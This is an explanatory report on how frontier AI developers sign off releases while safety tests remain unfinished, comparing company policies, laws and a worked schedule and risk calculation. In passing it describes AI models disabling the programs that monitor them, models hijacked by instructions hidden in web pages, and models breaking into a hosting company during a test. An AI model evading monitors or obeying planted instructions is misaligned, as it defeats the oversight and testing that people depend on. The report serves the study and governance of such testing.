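# Release sign-off and unfinished safety tests in frontier AI

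## What a release gate is and when testing counts as complete

A release gate is a point that an AI model may not pass until a named person or body has approved it. The recorded approval is called the sign-off. Companies that build the most capable models put gates before a release because such models could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Whoever signs relies on safety tests, but a release often has a set date, which sometimes arrives before the tests are finished. Early sign-off is sign-off given while planned safety tests are still unfinished. It raises two separate worries, that the tests will stay unfinished and that the published account of them will hide this.

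"Frontier" is a relative term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies it to general-purpose AI that is at most a year behind the best available performance. Because the same general-purpose model writes software, answers chemistry questions and chats with teenagers, a developer can't decide which tests to run from a short list of intended uses.

### What developers test, and who does the testing

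An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Capability is easy to distinguish from behaviour, which the literature often calls "propensity". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives hacking skill as an example of a capability and hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, as an example of a propensity. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to keep people from misusing dangerous capabilities.

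Companies usually test a model's capabilities before its safeguards. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a process in which a company first checks whether a model has crossed a capability threshold set in advance. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The safeguard tests are therefore the ones closest to the release date.

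Capability tests vary widely in the time and resources they need. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives rough durations. Comparing a model with an older one on automated question sets takes days. Testing a single skill that experts think novices lack and would need to make a weapon, such as laboratory technique, takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results are surprising. The most realistic method, in which novices work through a simulated attack with and without the model's help, uses so many resources that developers may not be able to do it for every model. A shortened schedule therefore probably cuts the slow tests first, and these tend to be the ones closest to the real threat.

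Most developers have their own assessment team, separate from the team that builds the model. They also bring in outside organisations such as Apollo Research, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. An outside tester may check the developer's work, try its own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The period when it can use the model before release is called the access window. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that this window often lasts days rather than weeks.

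### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of data, then trains it further to make it useful and safer. Throughout this process, the developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints. Two checkpoints a few weeks apart can differ in both ability and behaviour.

The company's own staff are often the first users, a step called internal deployment. Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on public releases. A limited release may follow, to trusted partners or to people hired to attack the model, or with a low cap on use. General release comes last. A company could put a gate at any of these steps. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, another outside tester, compared twelve published company policies and found that nine dealt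 with when or how often to test, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment.

At a release gate, someone with the authority to approve or stop the release makes that decision. The Frontier Model Forum describes companies that separate this person from the testers, so that the testers can judge safety without direct pressure from the project. The decision-maker still faces that pressure, because the job includes weighing safety against the company's other priorities. With the release, the developer usually publishes a system card, or model card. It reports the model's tests and risks, and is the only information about them that most people outside the company have.

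### Five gaps

Testing is complete for a given release decision when the developer has planned the tests that the decision needs, run them properly on the right version, and analysed the results before anyone signs off. The necessary tests are hard to define because opening a model to fifty trusted partners requires less evidence than opening it to everybody, and there is no agreed list for either. Still, testing can fall short in five distinct ways.

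A test plan may omit a needed test. Ziosi and colleagues find that company safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities and propensities, and look less systematically at the tools and permissions a model gets once it is in use. A team can overlook a test even with unlimited time, but a short schedule makes the omission hard to repair. Charnock and colleagues observe that outside testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones or re-run failed tests.

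Or the test was in the plan and nobody ran it. This is the gap with the plainest link to a date.

The test may have run on a different checkpoint from the one released. Early access gives testers longer to work, but it also gives the model more time to change. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much over a 20-working-day window that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. A developer can avoid this by freezing the model during testing, but this delays the release.

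Weak elicitation is harder to spot. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through means such as good instructions, suitable tools, enough computing time and repeated attempts. If a model gets one attempt at each of forty hacking exercises and solves six, it may be able to solve only those six, in which case ten attempts at each exercise would still give six. Or it may have a 15% chance on every exercise at every attempt. Then the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, about 80%, and a patient attacker could expect to solve around 32 of the forty. The single-attempt score is consistent with both possibilities. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Elicitation therefore has no natural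 finishing point, and it makes more sense to ask whether the testers' effort matched that of the people they worry about. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments this way, to relate a model's abilities to the skills and resources of different kinds of attacker.

Lastly, a developer can run a test without anyone analysing the results. Records of a model working on long tasks are an obvious example, because someone has to read them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of what a card should disclose about chemical and biological tests, including how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before deployment.

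### Partial reports and misleading ones

A report can have any of these gaps and still be honest, as long as it includes unfavourable results and states what the developer did not test. A developer that ran only half its tests can publish an honest card by stating which half it ran. Leaving out one bad result would make the card misleading, even if the developer had run every test.

McCaslin and colleagues describe a subtle form of selective reporting, in which a developer publishes only results obtained with safeguards switched on. Each number may be accurate, but the model looks less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a way round the safeguards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses a related worry called "safetywashing", where an organisation discloses information or meets formal metrics that create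 an appearance of safety but do little to improve it.

Some cases are borderline. OpenAI's April 2025 card for its model o3 gave both o3 and the older o1 a score of 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which asked for one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in a harder format that asks for every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier format may have hit its ceiling and so hidden a real gain. OpenAI had named the format in its card, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards. On these facts, a charge of dishonesty would be unjustified, but the testing was not sensitive enough, and a reader of the card would have concluded that nothing had changed.

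Outsiders can rarely answer such questions from what companies publish. Brundage and colleagues write that public information seldom has enough detail to show whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings.

### A six-week example

The following example uses an invented company and schedule to illustrate how the gaps arise and how visible they are. It is not evidence of how often they occur. The company has announced a release for Friday 10 July.

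- **Monday 1 June.** The head of testing writes a plan: a biology question set, a two-week study of novices doing laboratory tasks with the model's help, forty hacking exercises, an attack on the safeguards by an outside firm, and a search for deceptive behaviour in records of long tasks. The released model will be able to operate a web browser. Nobody plans a test of whether instructions hidden in a web page can take control of it.
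- **Monday 8 June.** Staff start to use checkpoint A. The testers run the biology set on it, and the score falls below the company's danger line.
- **Wednesday 24 June.** Further training produces checkpoint B, which is better at science. The company will release B. Nobody repeats the biology set.
- **Thursday 25 June.** The outside firm's access window opens, on checkpoint B. It lasts seven working days, to Friday 3 July, and the firm finishes its work on the safeguards.
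- **Monday 29 June.** Recruitment for the novice study has slipped so far that results cannot arrive before the release. The head of testing cancels it.
- **Tuesday 30 June.** The hacking exercises run on checkpoint B with one attempt each, and without the tools that would let the model try out its own code. It solves six of forty.
- **Monday 6 July.** The testers collect 3,000 records of long tasks. By Thursday morning they have read 400.
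- **Thursday 9 July.** The head of research signs.
- **Friday 10 July.** The company releases the model to everyone and publishes the system card.

| Gap | In the example | What a reader needs in order to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Test never planned | Hidden instructions in web pages | A comparison of the product's features with the tests in the card |
| Planned test not run | Novice study | The plan, published before testing began |
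| Other checkpoint | Biology set on A, release of B | The exact version tested and the version released |
| Weak elicitation | One attempt, missing tools | The number of attempts and the tools available |
| Results not analysed | 2,600 unread records | The number collected and the number read, or the time allowed for analysis |

If the card lists only the names of the tests and the scores, a careful reader will notice the missing browser test and nothing else. A card that followed the checklist of McCaslin and colleagues would also reveal the checkpoint and the elicitation, and at least strongly hint at the unread records. Their checklist covers only question sets on chemistry and biology, though they expect it to extend easily to other areas. Actual cards have fallen short of this standard. Reed and colleagues compared three from spring 2025, for o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google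 DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None gave full details of elicitation, although they were among the more detailed cards of their time. The comparison covers only three cards and one area of risk, and the cards are now more than a year old, so it can't establish what developers disclose today.

A checklist for reporting tests doesn't cover the novice study, because that test was never run. Without a plan dated before the testing, readers can't tell whether such a study was cancelled or never considered. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers may choose to write down their methods in advance, but cautions that a fixed plan is sometimes undesirable because testers often discover the flaws in a design only once they are using it.

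An honest card would have needed about five more sentences. If the model had switched off a monitoring program in three of the 400 records and the card's author had left this out, the card would have misled its readers, and no one outside the company could have known. The same would be true if the testers had read all 3,000 records.

The release gate required someone to sign off on 9 July, and that person wanted evidence to support the decision, so there was a plan, a budget and an outside firm with access to the model. Without the gate, there might have been no safety tests at all. But because the approval had a fixed date, the novice study was cancelled, the hacking tools were left unfinished and the reading stopped at 400 records. A gate prompts testing, but its deadline also limits it. Which effect is stronger must depend a good deal on whether the release proceeds or waits by default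 when tests are unfinished at the deadline.

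## What company policies and laws require before sign-off

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish their rules for approving a model. The rules are fairly clear about who signs, but they contain much less about what happens if a planned test is still running on the release date, which was the deciding question in the invented example.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in effect since 8 July. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels, High and Critical, for a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, in hacking, and in improving AI itself. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. Its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, and an upcoming model, Astra, looked as if it might reach the Critical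 level for hacking. No complete replacement seems to have appeared since. The old levels were still in use in November, when OpenAI rated a new model "Critical", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

| Question | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case leans heavily on comparison with other developers. | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. The board may reverse the decision. |
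| What must be finished first? | No fixed list of tests. A risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis for a significantly more capable public model. | Automated capability tests on every model in scope. Sufficient safeguards if the model reaches High. |
| What if a planned test is unfinished? | Silent. | The advisory group may ask for more evaluation. Silent on a test still running at the launch date. |
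| Does internal use need sign-off? | The officer approves "relevant" deployment decisions. Silent on which tests must come first. | Yes for some powerful internal systems, with extra safeguards for large-scale internal use at the High level for hacking. |

### Who can say no

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer runs the policy. The officer approves development and deployment decisions, checks that safety work has enough resources, reviews major contracts, and receives reports of policy violations. The officer also interprets the policy. If the head of testing and the head of product disagree about whether a cancelled study mattered, the officer decides what the policy requires and is also one of the two people who sign off.

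Anthropic has some checks on this role. Staff can report a suspected breach to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and at least one board member receives any report about the officer's own conduct. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, see each risk report after it is approved. They have to approve it themselves only when "marginal risk" is a major factor, meaning the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other developers' models already create.

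At OpenAI, a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads the test reports, judges how dangerous the model is and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group.

Under the framework, leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group has no power to "filibuster". This matters for early sign-off because a group that wanted another two weeks of testing could recommend waiting but could not force a delay by withholding its recommendation. The rule's obvious purpose is to stop a committee that never reports from holding a veto it was never given.

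Overruling the group would leave an internal record, because OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. The board's safety committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision, but the framework doesn't require either to review a decision before launch. It is less clear how the group works now. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team, which the framework belonged to.

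### What has to be finished

OpenAI has two kinds of capability test. "Scalable evaluations" are automated, and each has a preset score that indicates possible danger. Every model in scope goes through them before deployment. If a model stays below those scores, the advisory group may conclude that it hasn't reached the High capability level and recommend no further action. OpenAI carries out "deep dives" when the group requests them. These include laboratory studies, attacks on the model by human experts, and assessments by outside organisations.

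OpenAI's framework requires the quick automated tests but leaves the slow studies, which come closest to the real threat, to the discretion of a group that knows the launch date. OpenAI says it now releases models more often and needs tests that can keep up, with "periodic deeper dives" to confirm that the automated tests still work. This design is sensible if the automated tests reliably flag risks first. Their reliability depends on how recently somebody checked them against a slow study, and the framework doesn't set an interval for these checks.

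OpenAI sets a more demanding standard for running the automated tests, which should approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model it intends to deploy. Testers should use the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. A model that reaches High also needs a Safeguards Report before deployment. The report lists how severe harm could occur, the evidence that each safeguard works, the remaining risk, and any notable limitations of the information. An unfinished safeguard test could be listed among those limitations, where the people deciding on deployment would see it.

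Anthropic, by contrast, has loosened the link between risk reports and launches. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones, and says it will not publish one with each new model. A new public model needs its own published risk analysis only if Anthropic determines that it is significantly more capable than every model whose risks the company has already analysed publicly. The policy requires no new analysis for other new models, although the company still publishes system cards.

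Since a change in July, Anthropic's reports can describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. One reason for the change was to reduce deadline pressure. Writers no longer have to add last-minute developments, and the company expects more thorough reports as a result. But a sign-off can also end up relying on old evidence. For example, a report published on 1 July might describe the situation on 1 June, with the next report due by 1 January. If Anthropic then launched a model in late December and judged it only slightly better than its predecessors, the launch could rely on a published risk analysis nearly seven months old.

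A risk report must include the capability and alignment tests of each model it covers, with their results. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic doesn't require the report to list planned tests that were later dropped. It also doesn't name the tests in advance, saying it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold.

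Anthropic's policy currently allows sign-off before a required external review is finished. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version has lost important information to redaction, or when the trust asks for one. The board ordinarily receives the report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. The reviewer receives it within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment. If the report was approved and sent to the board on 1 March, the review could arrive around 7 April. Anthropic acknowledges the problem to some extent, as it wants to move towards finishing the external review before the board and the trust do their own.

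### What happens if it is not finished

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. An unfinished test would have triggered this pause only indirectly, because the commitment depended on whether the protections were in place.

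Version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, came closer to a rule about tests. It required either an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the danger thresholds or the stronger safeguards. Missing results count against release under this rule, because those who want to release the model must show that it is safe enough. But version 2 also softened the consequence of falling short. If Anthropic could not implement the required safeguards immediately, version 2.2 called for prompt action to reduce risk to acceptable levels until they were ready.

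Version 3 of Anthropic's policy makes two firm promises to delay models that could automate AI research, and both depend on its competitors' progress or safety measures. If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will pause development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs. The company may also pause at any other time.

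Anthropic argues for the change on the grounds that the risk to society depends on all developers. If one careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. This argument is much stronger for a pause of a year than for a pause of ten days to finish a laboratory study, and most unfinished tests would need only a short delay. Competition can therefore justify dropping an unconditional promise to stop, but it does little to justify having no rule for short delays. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, points out in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*, that the company could always revise its policy, and that people had come to see the earlier versions as more binding than they were. This is fair, though a company that revises a promise at least has to do so in public.

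OpenAI's restrictions on a model depend on how dangerous it is. It must not deploy a High model until the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For a Critical model, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be good enough. The advisory group can recommend more evaluation of the safeguards before deployment, but it "will strive" to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. These rules apply to models that testing has already shown to be dangerous, and there is no equivalent for a model whose danger is unknown because a deep dive has overrun.

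OpenAI applied its rule for Critical models to Astra. When it wrote the framework, it expected to update the text before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, it determined that Astra might already have done so. According to OpenAI, by 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were on hold until they met new security requirements, while others that met them continued. On 1 September, OpenAI designated the model Critical in *Path to Astra* and set out stronger safeguards for its release.

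The framework did constrain OpenAI here, or at least the company acted as if it did, and part of the work stopped at considerable cost. But OpenAI was writing the conditions for lifting the hold while the hold was delaying a valuable model. A standard that a company writes in that position may still be good, but outsiders have less reason to trust it than one written a year earlier, when nobody knew which model it would delay.

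### Use inside the company

Company policies have changed most on internal deployment, where they are also still the hardest to interpret. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers agents (AI systems that act with some independence) that substantially extend the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI's own staff use them. A model at the High level for hacking needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, goes further and describes a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to internal use, and from there to external use. The Safety Advisory Group may take part in these reviews but apparently doesn't have to. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also proposes requiring structured safety documents before it continues a large training run.

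Anthropic's officer approves deployment decisions, and the text does not restrict this to public releases. For internal use, however, the detailed duties apply after the decision. If Anthropic starts using a powerful model internally between two risk reports, the next report must explain how the company made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable. If the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. There has since been a dispute over how this deadline applies.

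Anthropic has sometimes been stricter in practice than its written policy requires. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the company held back an early version for a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff wide access, the first time it had done so. Internal use began on 24 February 2026, and the card came out six weeks later, on 7 April. Anthropic then kept the model from general release because of its hacking skill, though the card notes that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this.

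Two of Anthropic's most visible safety decisions of 2026 were therefore matters of judgement, outside its written sign-off requirements, so readers should be cautious about predicting a company's conduct from its policy. They also show that a review can be as short as 24 hours, which is enough for automated tests and some reading but hardly enough for slower tests. The same card mentions problems that Anthropic found in its safety processes after staff had begun to use the model.

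### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers published similar frameworks in 2025. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version requires a review of the safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) before general release of any model that has reached one of its "critical capability levels". For models that could speed up AI research, it extends the review to large-scale internal use. A corporate governance body must find the argument adequate. As at OpenAI, the strict requirement applies only after tests have shown that the model is dangerous.

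In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model at its highest risk level and to withhold any model at the level below. xAI's August 2025 framework was unusual in giving numerical thresholds. A model was fit to deploy if it answered fewer than one in twenty of a set of restricted questions and lied in fewer than half the cases of a published honesty test. Numerical thresholds have the advantage that a company can't meet them without running the tests. But xAI chose two tests that a computer can finish quickly, and passing them reveals little about what a skilled attacker could do with a week and good tools.

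Most of the policies that METR compared address when tests are run, but a testing schedule doesn't necessarily include a rule for what happens if a company misses it.

### The rules applied to the six-week example

OpenAI's framework would catch perhaps two of the five gaps that the invented company had on the day its head of research signed. The company ran the biology questions on checkpoint A but released checkpoint B, which goes against the framework's aim of testing the model that will be deployed. It also gave the model only one attempt at each hacking exercise, without tools to try out its code, which falls well short of the best available scaffolds.

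Cancelling the novice study would breach OpenAI's framework only if the advisory group had asked for the study. The missing browser test would not be a breach, because attacks through hidden instructions in web pages are not among the three areas that OpenAI tracks. The 2,600 unread records might matter if the model had reached High, since the company would then need an argument that the model won't misbehave on its own. Below High, the framework has no rule about reading them.

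Probably none of the five gaps would break an explicit rule in Anthropic's policy. The company promises "significant effort" in looking for evidence of risk, and the chief executive and the officer must find the assessment adequate. Conscientious people in those posts might well refuse to sign, but if they did sign, an employee who objected would have trouble identifying a rule they had broken.

### What the law adds

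The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks their models create. Providers can show compliance by following the Act's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Of the legal texts, the Code comes closest to requiring finished tests. A developer that signs it promises to carry out a full risk assessment before placing a model on the European market, and to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. By the time it places the model on the market, the developer must also give the EU's AI Office a report covering the tests and its reasons for going ahead.

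A developer acting in good faith may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the reasons for proceeding, but the full documentation of the tests can follow later. Formally, the extension covers only the writing, since the assessment must already be complete. But three weeks is also long enough to finish reading 2,600 records, and the AI Office would have to compare dated files to discover that the developer had done the analysis after the launch.

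The Code also gives 20 business days as a guide to adequate time for most outside evaluations. The firm in the invented example had seven. A developer can argue that a particular test needs less time. Developers may also go without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early enough and found nobody qualified.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. The framework must cover how the company reviews its assessments when it decides to deploy a model or to use it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't specify which tests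 to run or when they are complete. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including in these reports, so a developer that disclosed that it had run only half its tests would be in a much better position than one that implied it had run them all.

California requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so the wording of those frameworks has legal consequences. A company is much less likely to break a promise of "appropriate" testing than a promise of 20 days of outside testing, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

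Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and covers legal duties that go beyond it in separate compliance documents. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, applies the relevant parts of the company's internal approach to the Californian law and the European Code (OpenAI, 2026). Its Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond the law, so a company that breaches one of these may break a promise without committing an offence. It is still unclear how far courts will go. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls a "loss of control" in some 80 incidents and a culture that puts rapid development before safety. No court has yet tested these allegations.

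New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it doesn't yet bind anyone, according to the April 2026 Mondaq article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Its final version largely follows California's approach of published frameworks and reports, and similarly leaves completeness to the developer. Illinois SB 315 provides for audits, but what an audit can reveal about unfinished tests depends on the standard the auditor applies. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own framework will find nothing wrong with a dropped study if the framework never required one. Anthropic already commissions an outside review of this type roughly once a year, which covers whether the company followed its main procedures but not whether the results were good.

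Federal arrangements in the United States are voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let a government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release, but the government has no power to withhold approval. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. The Associated Press described its contents as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). OpenAI interprets its commitment as requiring independent assessments of its safety controls, and ITPro reports that it has signed up four outside organisations to carry them out within the company. Such assessments can be very useful, but they may not show whether the tests for a particular launch were finished.

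OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed firmer standards that all companies would share. A company would have to prove that it has sufficient safeguards each time its models were about to pass a set capability limit, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December. An industry-wide rule would address Anthropic's worry about stopping alone. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. It would base the limits partly on how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's own chief scientist concedes that laboratories' figures for this are hard to compare.

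### How a grading study scores the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 study, graded twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%.

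The gap between 35 and 52 is perhaps the most useful result, because it means that other companies already do, or at least promise, many of the things the top scorer leaves out. The rest of the scale consists of practices that no framework had fully adopted, such as a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

Two of the study's criteria bear on sign-off. One gives credit for testing at set increases in training compute and at fixed time intervals, and the other for having a defined procedure for go or no-go decisions. Both are reasonable, but a framework could score well on them and still allow early sign-off, because a defined procedure can lack a default for late tests. The study grades documents rather than conduct, so it would have given no credit for Anthropic's 24-hour review but full marks for a good promise that a company ignores. The grades predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy and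 shouldn't be used to judge the current text.

### Flexibility or loophole

Developers defend loose wording by arguing that detailed rules go out of date and can make testing worse. Anthropic's first policy, for example, required a round of evaluations every three months. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round three days late, and it reports on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) that the extra time allowed better elicitation and so better tests. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid "rushed elicitation". According to the policy's change log, the shorter interval had also pushed teams into frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones.

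Fixed lists of tests also caused problems. Anthropic found that its most accurate tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve them in advance. OpenAI used to check safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model, but stopped because it came to see the method as flawed. A company that had committed to either practice would have had to break that commitment to run a better test.

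These are the companies' own accounts, with no comparison group, but they are plausible and fit the Frontier Model Forum's caution about fixed plans. However, they support a narrower claim than the defence needs. In the three-day case, the tests weren't ready by the set date, the company let the date slip, and the tests improved. This supports letting tests run past a deadline, and it equally supports delaying a release until its tests are ready.

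The same Anthropic page also contains evidence for the other side. The company's review found four shortfalls, including the late round. In one area, Anthropic had used updated tasks without the policy change that a strict reading might have required. Some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best. In another area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It could identify these shortfalls because the first policy set specific requirements. Version 3.4 has neither the three-month interval nor the numerical margin, so at least two of the four would no longer count as failures, even with identical testing.

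Loose wording in these texts could let developers push unfinished tests through without breaking a stated rule, though this doesn't prove that they do. The case for flexibility applies to which tests to run, how to run them and how long to take, but not to whether the person signing should see a list of the planned tests that are incomplete, or whether the release waits by default. A company could write both rules in two sentences and still change its methods every week. OpenAI comes closest, with the "notable limitations" in its Safeguards Report and a promise to publish the scope of the testing it performed, but neither commitment clearly covers a cancelled study.

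Requiring every abandoned study to go on a list would give the head of testing a reason to plan fewer studies. OpenAI's automated set partly protects against this because no one can leave it out of the plan. Neither company sets such a minimum for the slow studies.

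## What theory predicts when approval has a date

Where company policies and laws do not cover unfinished tests, economic theory can still show which behaviour each possible rule would reward, but not how many developers behave that way. A small calculation shows how much can depend on the rule. Its numbers are invented, like those in the six-week schedule.

### One week or four

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a dangerous property, such as a tendency to switch off the programs that monitor it. If the property is present, each week of testing has a 20% chance of finding it, and the tests never raise a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the property, and the first week of testing catches 20 of them. That leaves 980 models with clean results, of which 80 are dangerous. The risk after one clean week is therefore 80/980, or 8.2%.

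This is Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. After n clean weeks it gives:

remaining risk = (0.1 × 0.8ⁿ) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.9)

| Clean weeks | Dangerous models among those with clean results | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 80 of 980 | 8.2% |
| 2 | 64 of 964 | 6.6% |
| 3 | 51 of 951 | 5.4% |
| 4 | 41 of 941 | 4.4% |
| 8 | 17 of 917 | 1.8% |

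Suppose the company accepts a risk of up to 5%. Under an evidence rule, it releases the model only once tests have brought the estimated risk below a set level, which here takes four weeks. Under a date rule, it releases the model on a set date unless a test has raised an alarm. If that date comes after one week, the company releases the model at an estimated risk of 8.2% and can truthfully say that its tests found nothing.

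If the company cancels the tests altogether, there is also no alarm. The date rule still allows release on the same day, with the risk still at 10%, while the evidence rule continues to block it.

The calculation overstates the value of testing because it treats every week as an independent chance to find a problem, when testers who repeat a method tend to miss the same things again. If the method could never find half of the dangerous cases, the risk would still be 5.3% after years of clean results. A company that allows release only when the risk is at most 5% would then need a different kind of test before it could approve the model.

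A company can keep both the one-week date and the 5% ceiling only if a week of testing has at least a 53% chance of finding the property. Gan (2026) derives a similar condition for AI development as a whole in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A regulator can guarantee both a risk ceiling and a fixed date only if safety research is productive enough. Otherwise, keeping to one means letting the other vary. In Gan's scenario, the productivity required is well over half of what the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured the actual productivity.

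A company in a hurry could also get around an evidence rule without changing the ceiling, by persuading the person who signs that its tests catch 53% of problems a week when they catch 20%. That claim is hard to check because nobody knows how many problems the tests have missed.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes an evidence rule that relies only on test runs, with no need for a starting guess like 10%. The developer draws tasks at random from the expected use, runs the system on each, and notes any failure of a kind it hasn't seen before. After every run, the method gives an upper limit on the chance that the next task will produce a new kind of failure, and testing stops once this limit falls below a chosen level. The limit remains valid however often the developer checks it, whereas with an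 ordinary confidence limit, someone who checks every day and stops on the first day it is low enough will stop too early more often than the stated error rate allows.

Such rules can require a lot of testing. If the 400 records that the invented company read were a random sample and all clean, the company could conclude by the ordinary method, with 95% confidence, only that failures occur in fewer than about 0.75% of tasks. Reading all 3,000 and finding them clean would have lowered that limit to 0.1%. Li and colleagues' method also counts failures without weighing their severity, and a failure rate of one in a thousand may be acceptable for garbled files but far too high for stolen passwords.

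### What a week of delay costs

In the example, another week of testing finds the property with a probability of 0.2 times the remaining risk. If a find prevents the harm, the extra week is worth having as long as

0.2 × remaining risk × harm > cost of a week's delay.

If the harm is as bad as 100 weeks of delay, the company should stop testing once the risk falls below 5%, which is after four weeks. If the harm is as bad as 1,000 weeks of delay, the company should test for 14 weeks, until the risk is below 0.5%. If the harm is less bad than 50 weeks of delay, the company should release the model without testing for this property.

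Stopping early therefore makes sense when the possible harm is small or easy to reverse, when further tests would find little, or when delay is itself dangerous, for instance because the new model closes a security hole in the old one. *AdaStop* (2026), a method for deciding when to stop labelling test cases for a neural network, uses a similar rule, stopping when the estimated fault rate falls below the ratio of cost to benefit. A version for cautious users requires the upper end of the margin of error to fall below that ratio.

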